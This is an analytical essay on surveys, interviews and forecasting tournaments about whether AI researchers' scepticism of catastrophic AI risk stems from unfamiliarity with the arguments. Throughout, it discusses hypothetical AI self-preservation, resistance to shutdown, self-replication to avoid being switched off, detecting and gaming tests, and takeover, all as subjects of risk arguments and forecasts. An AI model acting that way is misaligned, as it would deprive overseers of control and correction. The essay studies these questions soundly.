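| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
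| Some AIs may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
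| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

According to Field, the answers form two clusters. In the "tool" view, AI systems will have no goals of their own, people can switch them off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the "agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives of their own and researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who leaned towards the tool view tended to want AGI sooner and to know fewer of the safety terms.

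He found the clusters by linking pairs of answers with a correlation of at least 0.25. These links show that certain beliefs tend to go together, but not that researchers fall into two camps with few people in between. Other figures suggest that many are in between. The average rating for "tools without their own goals" was 3.06, almost exactly neutral. And since 77 per cent thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks while 43 per cent thought such risks overstated, at least 20 per cent must have agreed with both, which is consistent because a real danger can still be exaggerated.

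The table also casts doubt on the idea that instrumental convergence is what sceptics are missing. Academics and safety researchers differ by only about a third of a point on whether self-preservation drives will emerge. They differ by more than a point and a half on whether people can always turn such systems off, and by more than a point on whether existing methods can produce AGI, which is a question within machine-learning researchers' own field.

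### How closely familiarity and scepticism go together

People who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none, so differences in familiarity account for about 5 per cent of the variance in the answers. With about a hundred respondents, chance alone means that the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.04 to −0.4. Field overstates the relationship in his conclusion when he writes that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern.

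The safety researchers may account for much of it. Their average ratings are all multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example), which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship. People on such a fellowship learn the terms as part of their work, and most presumably applied because they were already concerned.

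A rough calculation shows how much seven people can matter. A correlation is the average, over everyone, of two scores multiplied together, with each score measured in standard deviations from the mean. The safety researchers' rating of the "overstated" statement was about 1.3 standard deviations below the mean. Suppose that their familiarity with instrumental convergence was 1.5 standard deviations above it (an invented figure, but a plausible one). They were about 8 per cent of those who gave a profession, so their contribution would be about

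0.08 × 1.5 × (−1.3) = −0.16

That is about two-thirds of the correlation. Field gives average ratings for each profession but reports this correlation only for the whole sample, so readers cannot tell how much of it would remain among ordinary academics and engineers.

The comparison for the term "scalable oversight" looks more striking. Of the people who knew the term well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, against 41 per cent of the others. But the first group can have had only about 25 people, so the 15 per cent is about four. The seven safety researchers gave the statement such a low average rating that none of them can have agreed with it. If all seven knew the term, leaving them out would raise the 15 per cent to a little over 20. That is still well below 41, though with so few people the difference could be partly chance.

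Based on the same figures, about one in ten of those who thought we could always turn AIs off knew the term scalable oversight, compared with about three in ten of those who did not agree. In the whole sample, about 3.5 per cent knew the term and thought we could always turn AIs off (0.23 × 0.15), and about 31.6 per cent thought so without knowing the term (0.77 × 0.41). The gap is smaller for instrumental convergence. Twenty-nine per cent of those familiar with that term agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, against 41 per cent of the rest. This implies that about 16 per cent of those who agreed knew the term, compared with about 24 per cent of the others.

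These figures support part of the defenders' complaint, because most of the sceptical respondents did not know the terms well. But neither did most of the people who rejected the sceptical statements, so defenders who discount dismissals by uninformed researchers should also discount worry from researchers who are equally uninformed.

### A short reading test

If ignorance causes scepticism, explaining the arguments should reduce it. Field tested this within the survey. Software randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, and respondents rated the nine statements again after reading. One text was an excerpt from Stuart Russell about alignment. Another came from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about technologies other than AI. The third came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of rapid progress in the near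 future. The fourth, a *Wired* article about preventing malicious use of AI, served as a baseline and mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Russell's text got the most favourable ratings. Field takes the small shifts as a sign that researchers hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. That is possible, but only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text if the groups were equal, so the test could reliably detect only a large difference between texts. The result does not show that the arguments fail to persuade, and longer experiments are a better guide to whether they do.

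Some readers explained what they disliked, and their comments do not sound defensive. One objected that the text extrapolated from a graph, and that by the same logic Moore's law would eventually produce transistors smaller than the smallest length in physics. Another compared it to Ray Kurzweil's argument that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would have human-level intelligence. These comments dispute a forecast of when AGI will arrive, so they address the first step of the argument for risk. They do not address the steps about goals, but the text was about rapid progress and gave readers little about goals to respond to.

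### Interviews in 2022

Field took his nine statements from objections that researchers had raised in interviews. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) describes the 97 interviews, which were held in February and March 2022 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. They took place before ChatGPT appeared, so they show what researchers knew when few people outside the field had used a language model.

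Ninety-two of the interviewees had submitted papers to NeurIPS or to ICML, another major machine-learning conference, and the other five came by recommendation. The invitation offered payment and asked about the benefits and risks of AI in general, without mentioning AI safety. This made people less likely to take part out of an existing interest in AI safety. The interviewer later recalled that fewer than about 5 per cent of those invited from the conferences took part, and those who did may have been unusually sociable or interested in the money.

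The interviewer presented two arguments and, after each, asked what the researcher thought of it. The first used the example of an AI acting as chief executive, which is told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. According to this argument, engineers do not know how to turn such wishes into mathematics, so a highly intelligent system will not do exactly what its designers intended, which is dangerous. The second argument was that such a system would have an incentive to stop people from shutting it down or limiting it.

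Seventy-six per cent of the researchers had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41 per cent had heard of AI alignment. Two people later coded the transcripts and counted 55 researchers who called the alignment argument valid at some point, 40 who never did, and two who gave no usable answer. Fifty-eight called the argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 of the 55 said both in one conversation. Many of them may have been hearing the argument for the first time and thinking aloud.

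Researchers who had heard of alignment were only slightly more likely to accept the argument. Thirty of the 55 who accepted it had never heard of alignment, which implies that roughly 25 of the 40 who had heard of it accepted the argument (about 62 per cent), compared with 30 of the 57 who had not (about 53 per cent). In groups this small, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Gates looked at several measures, including results from Katja Grace's 2022 survey, and concluded that people who already knew of the field were "weakly but fairly robustly" more sympathetic.

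About 15 researchers knew of alignment and still did not accept the argument, which makes it harder to attribute scepticism simply to not having heard it. But about half of the newcomers thought the argument valid on first hearing, which counts against the critics' claim that experts find it absurd.

Those who objected usually gave reasons. Some expected engineers to solve alignment problems in the ordinary course of building AI, or to catch failures in testing before release. Others said that designers would not choose an objective with such consequences, or that alignment need not be perfect. The most common objections to the second argument were that designers would avoid creating the incentive and that people or other AI systems would supervise the system. Seventeen worried more about people misusing AI, and eleven thought other threats to humanity were more serious.

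Each of the objections to the two arguments addresses a specific step, which many published dismissals do not do. Proponents have replies, for example that testing may fail if a system can tell it is being tested. Some interviewees also pointed out that people have alignment problems with one another, which suggests that badly aligned AI would not necessarily be worse than badly behaved people. That reasoning holds for systems about as capable as a person, but the argument is about systems that are much more capable. The expectation that engineers will solve the problem as they go is harder to answer, because it is a prediction about engineering, and in 2022 neither side had much evidence about how such work would go.

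Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five or six months later, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51 per cent) said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15 per cent) said that it had led them to do something new at work. This is a surprisingly large effect for a single conversation, but Gates did not ask which beliefs had changed or in which direction. People may also have wanted to please an interviewer they had liked, and there was no comparison group of researchers who had talked about something else. Gates found it strange that none of the 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

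The coding has weaknesses too. One person did most of it, somewhat haphazardly by the project's own account, and knew what each researcher had said on other topics. The interviewer also skipped some questions when a researcher seemed frustrated or unlikely to be interested. For example, only 58 people have a recorded answer on whether they changed their minds during the conversation, so the 24 who said yes are a larger share than they would have been if everyone had answered.

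### Written interviews from 2011 to 2013

An earlier interview series shows how easily an interviewer can think an expert is ignorant when the question is at fault. Alexander Kruel emailed a list of questions to well-known researchers and published their answers on LessWrong. A LessWrong member, Gyrodiot, later collected the answers in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (2020), which records that the series ran from 2011 to 2013 and that Kruel asked for the probabilities of events such as self-modifying AI causing human extinction within a century.

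Some replies were plain dismissals. Pat Hayes, a veteran AI researcher, put the chance of extinction at zero and called the idea "ludicrous". The computer scientist Peter Bentley thought it more likely that "your pot plant will take over the world". But Hayes also gave a reason. He imagined a superintelligent machine as an unworldly scholar whose only goal is to answer questions, which is close to the tool objection that Holden Karnofsky later developed. One reader replied that a machine with that goal would gather resources to answer better. That was a fair reply, but the same reader had also called Hayes the most clueless of the group.

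Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, did know some of the literature. He had looked at LessWrong and recommended an article by Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had written about the drives that advanced AI would have. Nilsson thought it 90 per cent likely that human-level AI would become vastly superhuman within five years, but he put the chance that badly made AI would cause human extinction this century at 0.01 per cent. He still wanted some work on safety to start at once.

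Another reader observed that, apart from Nilsson, the researchers in his group did not seem to know Omohundro's argument about AI drives, now called instrumental convergence. This is an early form of the defenders' complaint, but the reader inferred it from short answers to questions that did not include the argument. The mathematician and computer scientist Peter Gacs assumed that the questions came from Kurzweil's books, which he said he had not read. The latest version of the questions, which Gyrodiot reproduces, includes none about what respondents have read.

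Several researchers declined to answer. One wrote of the subject, "I am sure I should know more about this, but I don't", and would not give a firm opinion in public. Another said that speculation about AI's effects was best left to science fiction writers. A survey of published opinion would miss the first, more modest reply. Comments from Kruel's readers may also have discouraged experts from speaking up. One researcher who had read them remarked, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot."

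### Which causes which

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. His correlation fits that explanation, but it would also appear if scepticism kept people from reading the research, or if a researcher's discipline and training affected both what they had read and what they thought.

The best evidence that ignorance causes scepticism comes from the 2022 interviews, in which 30 people who had never heard of alignment accepted the argument once somebody explained it. But in Grace's 2023 survey, people who had thought little about the subject were not noticeably less worried than others, as they should have been if ignorance were the main cause. Familiarity also seems to have grown. In 2022, 41 per cent of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment, and in Field's later survey 70 per cent of the academics knew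 at least a little about the alignment problem. Concern in Grace's surveys did not grow nearly as much over those years, although these were different groups answering different questions.

Scepticism may also cause ignorance. A researcher who thinks AGI is centuries away has little reason to read about what goals it would have, and 42 per cent of Field's respondents thought it too far away to worry about. Gates found that believing AGI would come was roughly a precondition for concern, and that people who thought it would never come rarely reported changing their minds. Someone with good grounds to reject the first step of the argument can reasonably skip the rest, but this is less reasonable for someone who expects AGI in fifty years, since the later steps might still be true when it arrives. Senior researchers in the interviews were somewhat more likely to have heard of alignment, perhaps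 because they had been in the field longer. This is one sign that many people hear about it without looking for it.

Researchers' specialties and training offer the simplest explanation for the survey's correlation, because the safety researchers may account for much of it. In the 2022 interviews, researchers in reinforcement learning, who train systems to pursue rewards, also seemed more sympathetic to the arguments than those in computer vision, though Gates warns that the comparisons between subfields were too chaotic to trust. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic too (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people, with no correction for the many comparisons made). That correlation is larger than the one with familiarity in Field's survey, but it does not show that the arguments are sound.

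Where researchers work may also matter. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. Field and colleagues call this an "epistemic divide". The company researchers may know something the academics don't, for instance from using unreleased systems. They may also have absorbed their colleagues' expectations, or have a financial interest in believing their products will transform the world.

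All three influences could be at work, and a single survey cannot separate them. The direction of cause hardly matters for the complaint that many experts had not engaged with the arguments, because a researcher who has not read an argument has not engaged with it. It matters much more for the further claim that sceptics would change their minds if they read more. If scepticism comes first, or if a researcher's field explains both the scepticism and the lack of reading, then more reading may change few minds. A test would have to give randomly chosen researchers much more than a five-minute passage to read, and compare them with others who had read something else.

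## Whether reading and debate change minds

Three other projects have examined whether reading or debate changes minds about AI risk, but none was a long, randomised trial with AI researchers. Scott Alexander's project had a comparison group, but he used readers of his blog and gave them one essay each. Two later projects kept people arguing for months, but the sceptics in them were mostly forecasters, and neither had a comparison group that stayed out of the debate.

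### Reading one essay

In 2016 Alexander asked his readers to help him compare persuasive essays about AI risk. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, he assigned each volunteer one of five essays based on the last digit of their date of birth. Four argued that advanced AI could be dangerous, including a popular article from the website Wait But Why and a draft of Alexander's own guide to the subject. The fifth, a placebo, was an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the writers' names, and two-thirds of the volunteers had no idea who had written theirs. Seventy per cent said they read to the end.

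On average, people's concern about AI risk rose by half a point on a scale from 1 to 10. The four AI essays were about equally effective, and reliably more effective than the placebo. A month later, about two-thirds of the effect remained.

Volunteers also rated steps in the argument. After reading, they thought it a little more likely that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile (6.8, up from 6.4) and that human-level AI would become superintelligent within a year (5.2, up from 4.8). Their rating for superintelligence within 30 years stayed at 7.3. They most doubted a very fast takeoff and human-level AI before 2100. Alexander found this encouraging, since the case for risk does not strictly depend on either.

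If ignorance keeps people sceptical, the readers who knew least should have moved furthest. Alexander concluded that they had not. The 38 per cent with only "a little familiarity" became 0.8 points more concerned, which he considered close to the overall average of 0.5. But that average includes them. For both figures to be right, everyone else must have moved by only about

(0.5 − 0.38 × 0.8) / 0.62 ≈ 0.3

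so the less familiar readers moved more than twice as far. The figures are rounded and the smaller group's is noisy, but they fit the defenders' view better than Alexander thought. Even so, 0.8 points on a ten-point scale is a modest change.

Some of the reported change may have been politeness. A commenter pointed out that volunteers could tell which essays were meant to persuade them, and wondered whether someone "less beloved" would get the same result. Alexander had asked half of the volunteers for their views only after reading, so that they had no earlier answer to raise, and their results were similar. But they could still have been generally inclined to agree with him. The follow-up is even weaker evidence, because only 2,347 of the 3,627 people who took the first survey also took the second.

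These volunteers do not represent experts. They read Alexander's blog and had time for a long essay. In the post that invited them, Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment*, he especially welcomed people who thought AI risk was stupid. Yet only about 2 per cent of participants had never heard of the debate, and 60 per cent knew it at least fairly well. An AI researcher would also have technical knowledge that most of them lacked, which might expose a flaw in an essay or make its claims easier to believe.

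Readers' comments show that an essay can fail to address their doubts. One volunteer found it "violently counterintuitive" to call a machine intelligent if all it wanted was to make paper clips, and found little in the essay that dealt with this. Another gave up on her essay when it wrongly assumed she was thinking that a clever machine would see how pointless paper clips are. In a conversation, the other person could have found out what each of them doubted.

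### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, researchers affiliated with the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the risks from various threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, explains that it asked both groups for numbers because people at hearings and workshops on these risks tend to assume the risks are large enough to matter but seldom state the belief they are starting from.

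The specialists included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and people who study existential risk at think tanks. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. For AI-caused catastrophe, which includes disasters well short of extinction, their estimates were 12 and 2.13 per cent. The experts were also more pessimistic about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was widest for AI.

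Participants had incentives to share their best arguments and discussed them for four months, but neither side "materially moved the other's views", according to Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people seek confirmation of their existing beliefs when they run little risk of soon being embarrassed by events. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

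The second observation suggests a bias. The first is weaker evidence, because someone who honestly expected AI to become dangerous in 2050 would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

Some readers of the results blamed the tournament itself. Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction, and would not absorb them in a couple of months while discussing a dozen other questions. Another participant recalled that discussion dwindled over the months. Peter McCluskey, who also took part, said he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten there were clever people who thought recent progress in AI was hype, and he was not ready to explain why he disagreed. When debates like this one change few minds, it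 may be partly because people defend the arguments about AI risk badly.

Some of the tournament's short-range forecasts can now be checked. The median expert expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both forecasts were much too late, but the experts' was closer. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary account, says a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated progress, and that superforecasters had given a probability of only 9.7 per cent to benchmark results that came true.

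This is a reason to trust superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress. It provides little evidence about what advanced AI would do, and the two groups often agreed about the near future while disagreeing about extinction.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned

The Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive project over eight weeks in April and May 2023 to find out why the disagreement persisted. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would sway them.

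The sceptical group consisted of eleven people who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The eleven concerned participants were safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and several had good forecasting records. The organisers expected them to put the chance above 10 per cent. They found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

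The sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's series of essays on why this could be the most important century, and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. Everyone debated on a private forum and, every two weeks, had a call with someone from the other side in which each summarised the other's position. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

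The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or the world economy stayed below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the usual one because it leaves out a future in which billions of people live permanently under the control of machines. Joseph Carlsmith's version of the argument ends in such a loss of power, so a forecaster could give a low probability and still accept his conclusion.

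The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. These changes are similar in terms of odds, though very different in percentage points. The sceptics' odds rose by a factor of 1.2, and the concerned group's fell by a factor of 1.33, from 1:3 to 1:4. The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' before the project and about 210 times afterwards.

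Even this movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three cited how governments and the public were responding to AI, since GPT-4 had just come out and regulators were starting to react. A fourth had learnt more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and a fifth moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI "takeover" that people survive. The sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

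### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap and found "moderate evidence against" the first, that participants had not engaged enough, were not good enough, or did not understand the other side. Apart from the hours of work, their main evidence is a final survey in which they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics listed the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence, the speed of progress and the pressure on companies to be careless among their opponents' arguments. The concerned group knew that sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, that extinction would require many things to go wrong, and that the case was mostly theoretical.

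By the standard of engagement used here, these sceptics did much better than most published critics, partly because they kept answering replies for two months. Many would object to being called dismissive. One wrote that for the sceptics "a 1% risk is a high risk".

The evidence has gaps, though. The organisers judged the summaries themselves and did not ask participants whether the other group had understood them, but some volunteered that it had not. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary also noticed that the sceptics' account of their opponents' case omits the first argument on the concerned group's list, that survival would require many things to go right. This omission is important because the debate was partly about whose forecast required more things to happen.

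The organisers chose sceptics who had already spent four months in the tournament and still put the risk below 1 per cent, so the group excluded anyone the arguments had persuaded by then. The results suggest that these stubborn sceptics were not ignorant of the arguments, which the project was well suited to test. But it is a poor test of how many people would change their minds on studying the case for the first time.

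### What would change their minds

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, they should agree more once they know what happened. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all about events by 2030. Each participant estimated how likely an event was and how likely they would think a catastrophe was if it happened.

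No single question explained much of the disagreement. One reason is that people with very low estimates of the risk cannot consistently think they are likely to raise them greatly. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can see at most a 10 per cent chance that she will later put it at 1 per cent or more, because her present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

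The question that would do most to bring the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves without help, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. The median sceptic gave this a 1 per cent chance, and the median concerned participant 25 per cent. Some version of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

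The effect was still small, as in the typical pairing of Blake, a sceptic, with Yael, who was concerned. The organisers assigned both aliases.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If testers find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought the finding 15 per cent likely and Yael 31.5 per cent. Combining their odds gives about 22 per cent, so the gap they should expect afterwards is

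0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

This is about one point less than the present gap. Using a logarithmic measure of disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate the reduction as 5.35 per cent, or 1.2 points.

The table also shows that Blake and Yael would move closer mainly if years of progress passed without these capabilities, which would reassure Yael. If testers found the capabilities, Yael would be alarmed and Blake would barely change his view. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake, and their median estimate would rise tenfold, to 1 per cent. Sceptics often said they wanted demonstrations rather than theory, and that rise is consistent with this, but most of them would still be far below the concerned group.

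One sceptic, James, said he would not be very worried because the models might only just pass the test, they could do so without harming anyone, and people would respond by strengthening their safeguards. Some concerned participants said they would feel safer if models passed, because it would show that testers were catching dangerous abilities in time. AI systems' behaviour since 2023 is already relevant to this crux, but people who agree that it has been met may still disagree about what that means.

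Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves had changed their minds. Sceptics would learn most from seeing superforecasters become more worried, and the concerned from seeing at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates, which would lower the concerned group's own median to 6 per cent. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about the researchers said it would make no difference to them. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably took a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, rather than planning to copy it. If so, neither group expected the other's experts to respond well to evidence.

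These conditional forecasts are fragile. In one question, participants had to suppose that AI had killed people in two separate incidents, the second worse than the first. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on it, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 37 per cent. When they spent an hour on a version of the same question, it was 17 per cent, lower than their estimate without any such incidents. Each group had only eleven people, so the ranking of most of the questions could also be due to chance.

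### Agreement over a thousand years

The evidence was much stronger for the third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the longer term. Both groups were confident that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields of thought (the median probability was 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent among the concerned). So these sceptics accepted something close to the first step of the argument. They disagreed with the concerned group about how soon AI would surpass people at everything that matters, whether it would acquire goals that led it to kill everyone, how hard killing everyone would be, and how well society would respond.

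The two groups differed most on whether AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100. The concerned group's median probability was 12 per cent, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02 per cent. The sceptics agreed that an AI system could have such a goal but saw no reason to think it more likely than the many other goals a system might have. Several expected AI to remain a tool, or thought it would struggle to act in the physical world without much better robots. The sceptics also gave a median 20 per cent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4 per cent for the concerned group.

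When the organisers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the groups' answers were much closer. The range covered extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| When a bad outcome from AI first happens | Concerned (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
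| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

In the last row, the median is 40 per cent for the concerned and 30 per cent for the sceptics. The columns do not add up exactly because each figure is a separate median. The two groups differ mainly on timing. The median date they gave for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, though three sceptics said never.

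This agreement has limited significance. Someone may expect a bad outcome because governments will use AI to make life miserable, but that doesn't support the argument about misaligned goals. The sceptics gave a median probability of 4 per cent to a large fall in well-being by 2100 caused by people misusing AI, compared with 2 per cent for the concerned group. Also, no one has a record of forecasting over centuries. In one large comparison that showed how accurate superforecasters could be, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days.

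Still, the sceptics' answers do not support ignoring the subject. Their figures put the danger by far the highest in the next two centuries, at about 10 per cent per century until 2100 and 12 per cent in the following century, compared with only 2.4 per cent per century after that. Rosenberg and colleagues say the sceptics spread the danger more evenly over the thousand years, which is true in comparison with the concerned group.

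### Weak arguments or fixed worldviews

The fourth explanation was that the groups disagreed about much more than AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about the future seldom turn out right. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans, a cleverer species, arrived on their continents. Each side thought the other was making an extraordinary claim and so needed to supply extraordinary evidence.

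Teshi, a concerned participant, described how this affected people's calculations. Sceptics multiplied the probabilities of all the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned multiplied the probabilities of all the things that must go right for it to survive. If each list has five items, each with a 50 per cent chance, the first method gives about a 3 per cent chance of extinction (0.5⁵) and the second about a 3 per cent chance of survival. Each calculation is valid if its list is right, but the two groups disagreed about which list was right and found no way to settle it.

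Rosenberg and colleagues say their results raise questions about how much explicit argument shapes beliefs on this subject, compared with worldviews that people find hard to put into words. A simpler possibility is that the sceptics understood the arguments and found them weak. Two readers debated this in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. One suggested that the concerned group relied on long theoretical arguments because it was predicting a break with history, while sceptics could point to the historical record. The other agreed but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. If such an argument doesn't persuade clever people with good forecasting records, he wrote, it is probably not good enough to be an exception. He added that the superforecasters had little to lose by admitting a mistake, whereas safety researchers, if right, are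 among the most important people in history.

The reply is a serious challenge to defenders, who can no longer say that every well-informed person ends up agreeing with them. But the sceptics' arguments didn't persuade the concerned group much either, and several members of that group also had good forecasting records. If failing to persuade able opponents shows that an argument is weak, it counts against both sides. The superforecasters earned their record on questions that resolve within a year or two, and their forecast for the Olympiad was wrong by ten years.

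Adversarial collaborations in other subjects suggest that failing to converge is normal. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who discussed their own projects, about 34 per cent described a change of belief, 24 per cent described none, and about 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. Few abandoned their original theory.

Yet people do change deeply held beliefs when given relevant facts. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that conversations with an AI system substantially and durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The system answered each person's own reasons with evidence, and the effect persisted when people thought they were talking to a human. A conspiracy theory is usually about something that has already happened, so there are facts to look up. The participants in the 2023 project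 had arguments, analogies and each other's estimates, but very little new evidence about what advanced AI would do.

Weak arguments and fixed worldviews can both help explain why disagreement persists. An argument can be too weak to overcome one person's strong initial doubt and still give reasonable grounds for worry to someone who began with less doubt. Suppose it favours danger by 3 to 1. A person who starts with a 0.1 per cent probability of danger should end at about 0.3 per cent, and one who starts at 10 per cent should end at 25. Both have responded correctly, but the gap between them has grown from about 10 percentage points to about 25. Bringing them close together would take either much stronger evidence or a way to show that one of the starting points was unreasonable.

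AI researchers might respond differently from superforecasters. They know more about the systems, and many have never considered the arguments, whereas the sceptical superforecasters had considered them for months. The claim that reading the case for risk would change the minds of machine-learning researchers who have not yet read it is still largely untested, because Vael Gates's interviews and Severin Field's short reading test are too limited to settle it.

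## Critics who say the subject deserves less attention

The sceptics in the 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours on the argument for risk. Many other critics think it deserves far less time. They argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, that it benefits the companies building AI, or that it comes from an ideology. None of these objections shows that a step in the case for risk is false, so each could be right even if the danger is real. Other critics attack particular steps, and some make both kinds of objection.

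### Distraction from present harms

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru responded the next month at RightsCon, a human-rights conference. In Swoboda and colleagues' summary, she views such talk as a diversion tactic used by people who invest heavily in AI companies. *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote in *Scientific American* that AI causes real harm and people should focus on that "over the end-of-humanity hype". Such critics are concerned about harms such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography, misinformation and the loss of privacy.

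Some critics accept that the danger may be real and dispute only its priority. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) grants that very capable AI could pose extreme risks, but puts more urgent harms first because researchers have limited resources. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but did not rule out catastrophe.

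Critics who call long-term AI risk a distraction assume that something else matters more. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century, time spent on preventing it is not wasted, but if the chance is one in a billion, most of that time probably is. These critics therefore have to assume that the risk is small, or at least that nobody can do anything useful about it yet, so their argument cannot show that the risk is small.

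The philosopher Huw Price replied to *Nature* in *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024), arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He recalls the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. Critics of the warnings would have to be extraordinarily confident to put the chance of an AI catastrophe below that.

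Price's principle answers "stop talking" well, but it is a weaker answer to Brookings. It shows that somebody should monitor the danger, but not whether that means a hundred researchers or a tenth of a government's budget. Since anybody can allege a catastrophe, Price also has to say which warnings to take seriously. For this he relies on the standing of experts such as Stuart Russell, so his reply depends on whether AI researchers are good judges of this question.

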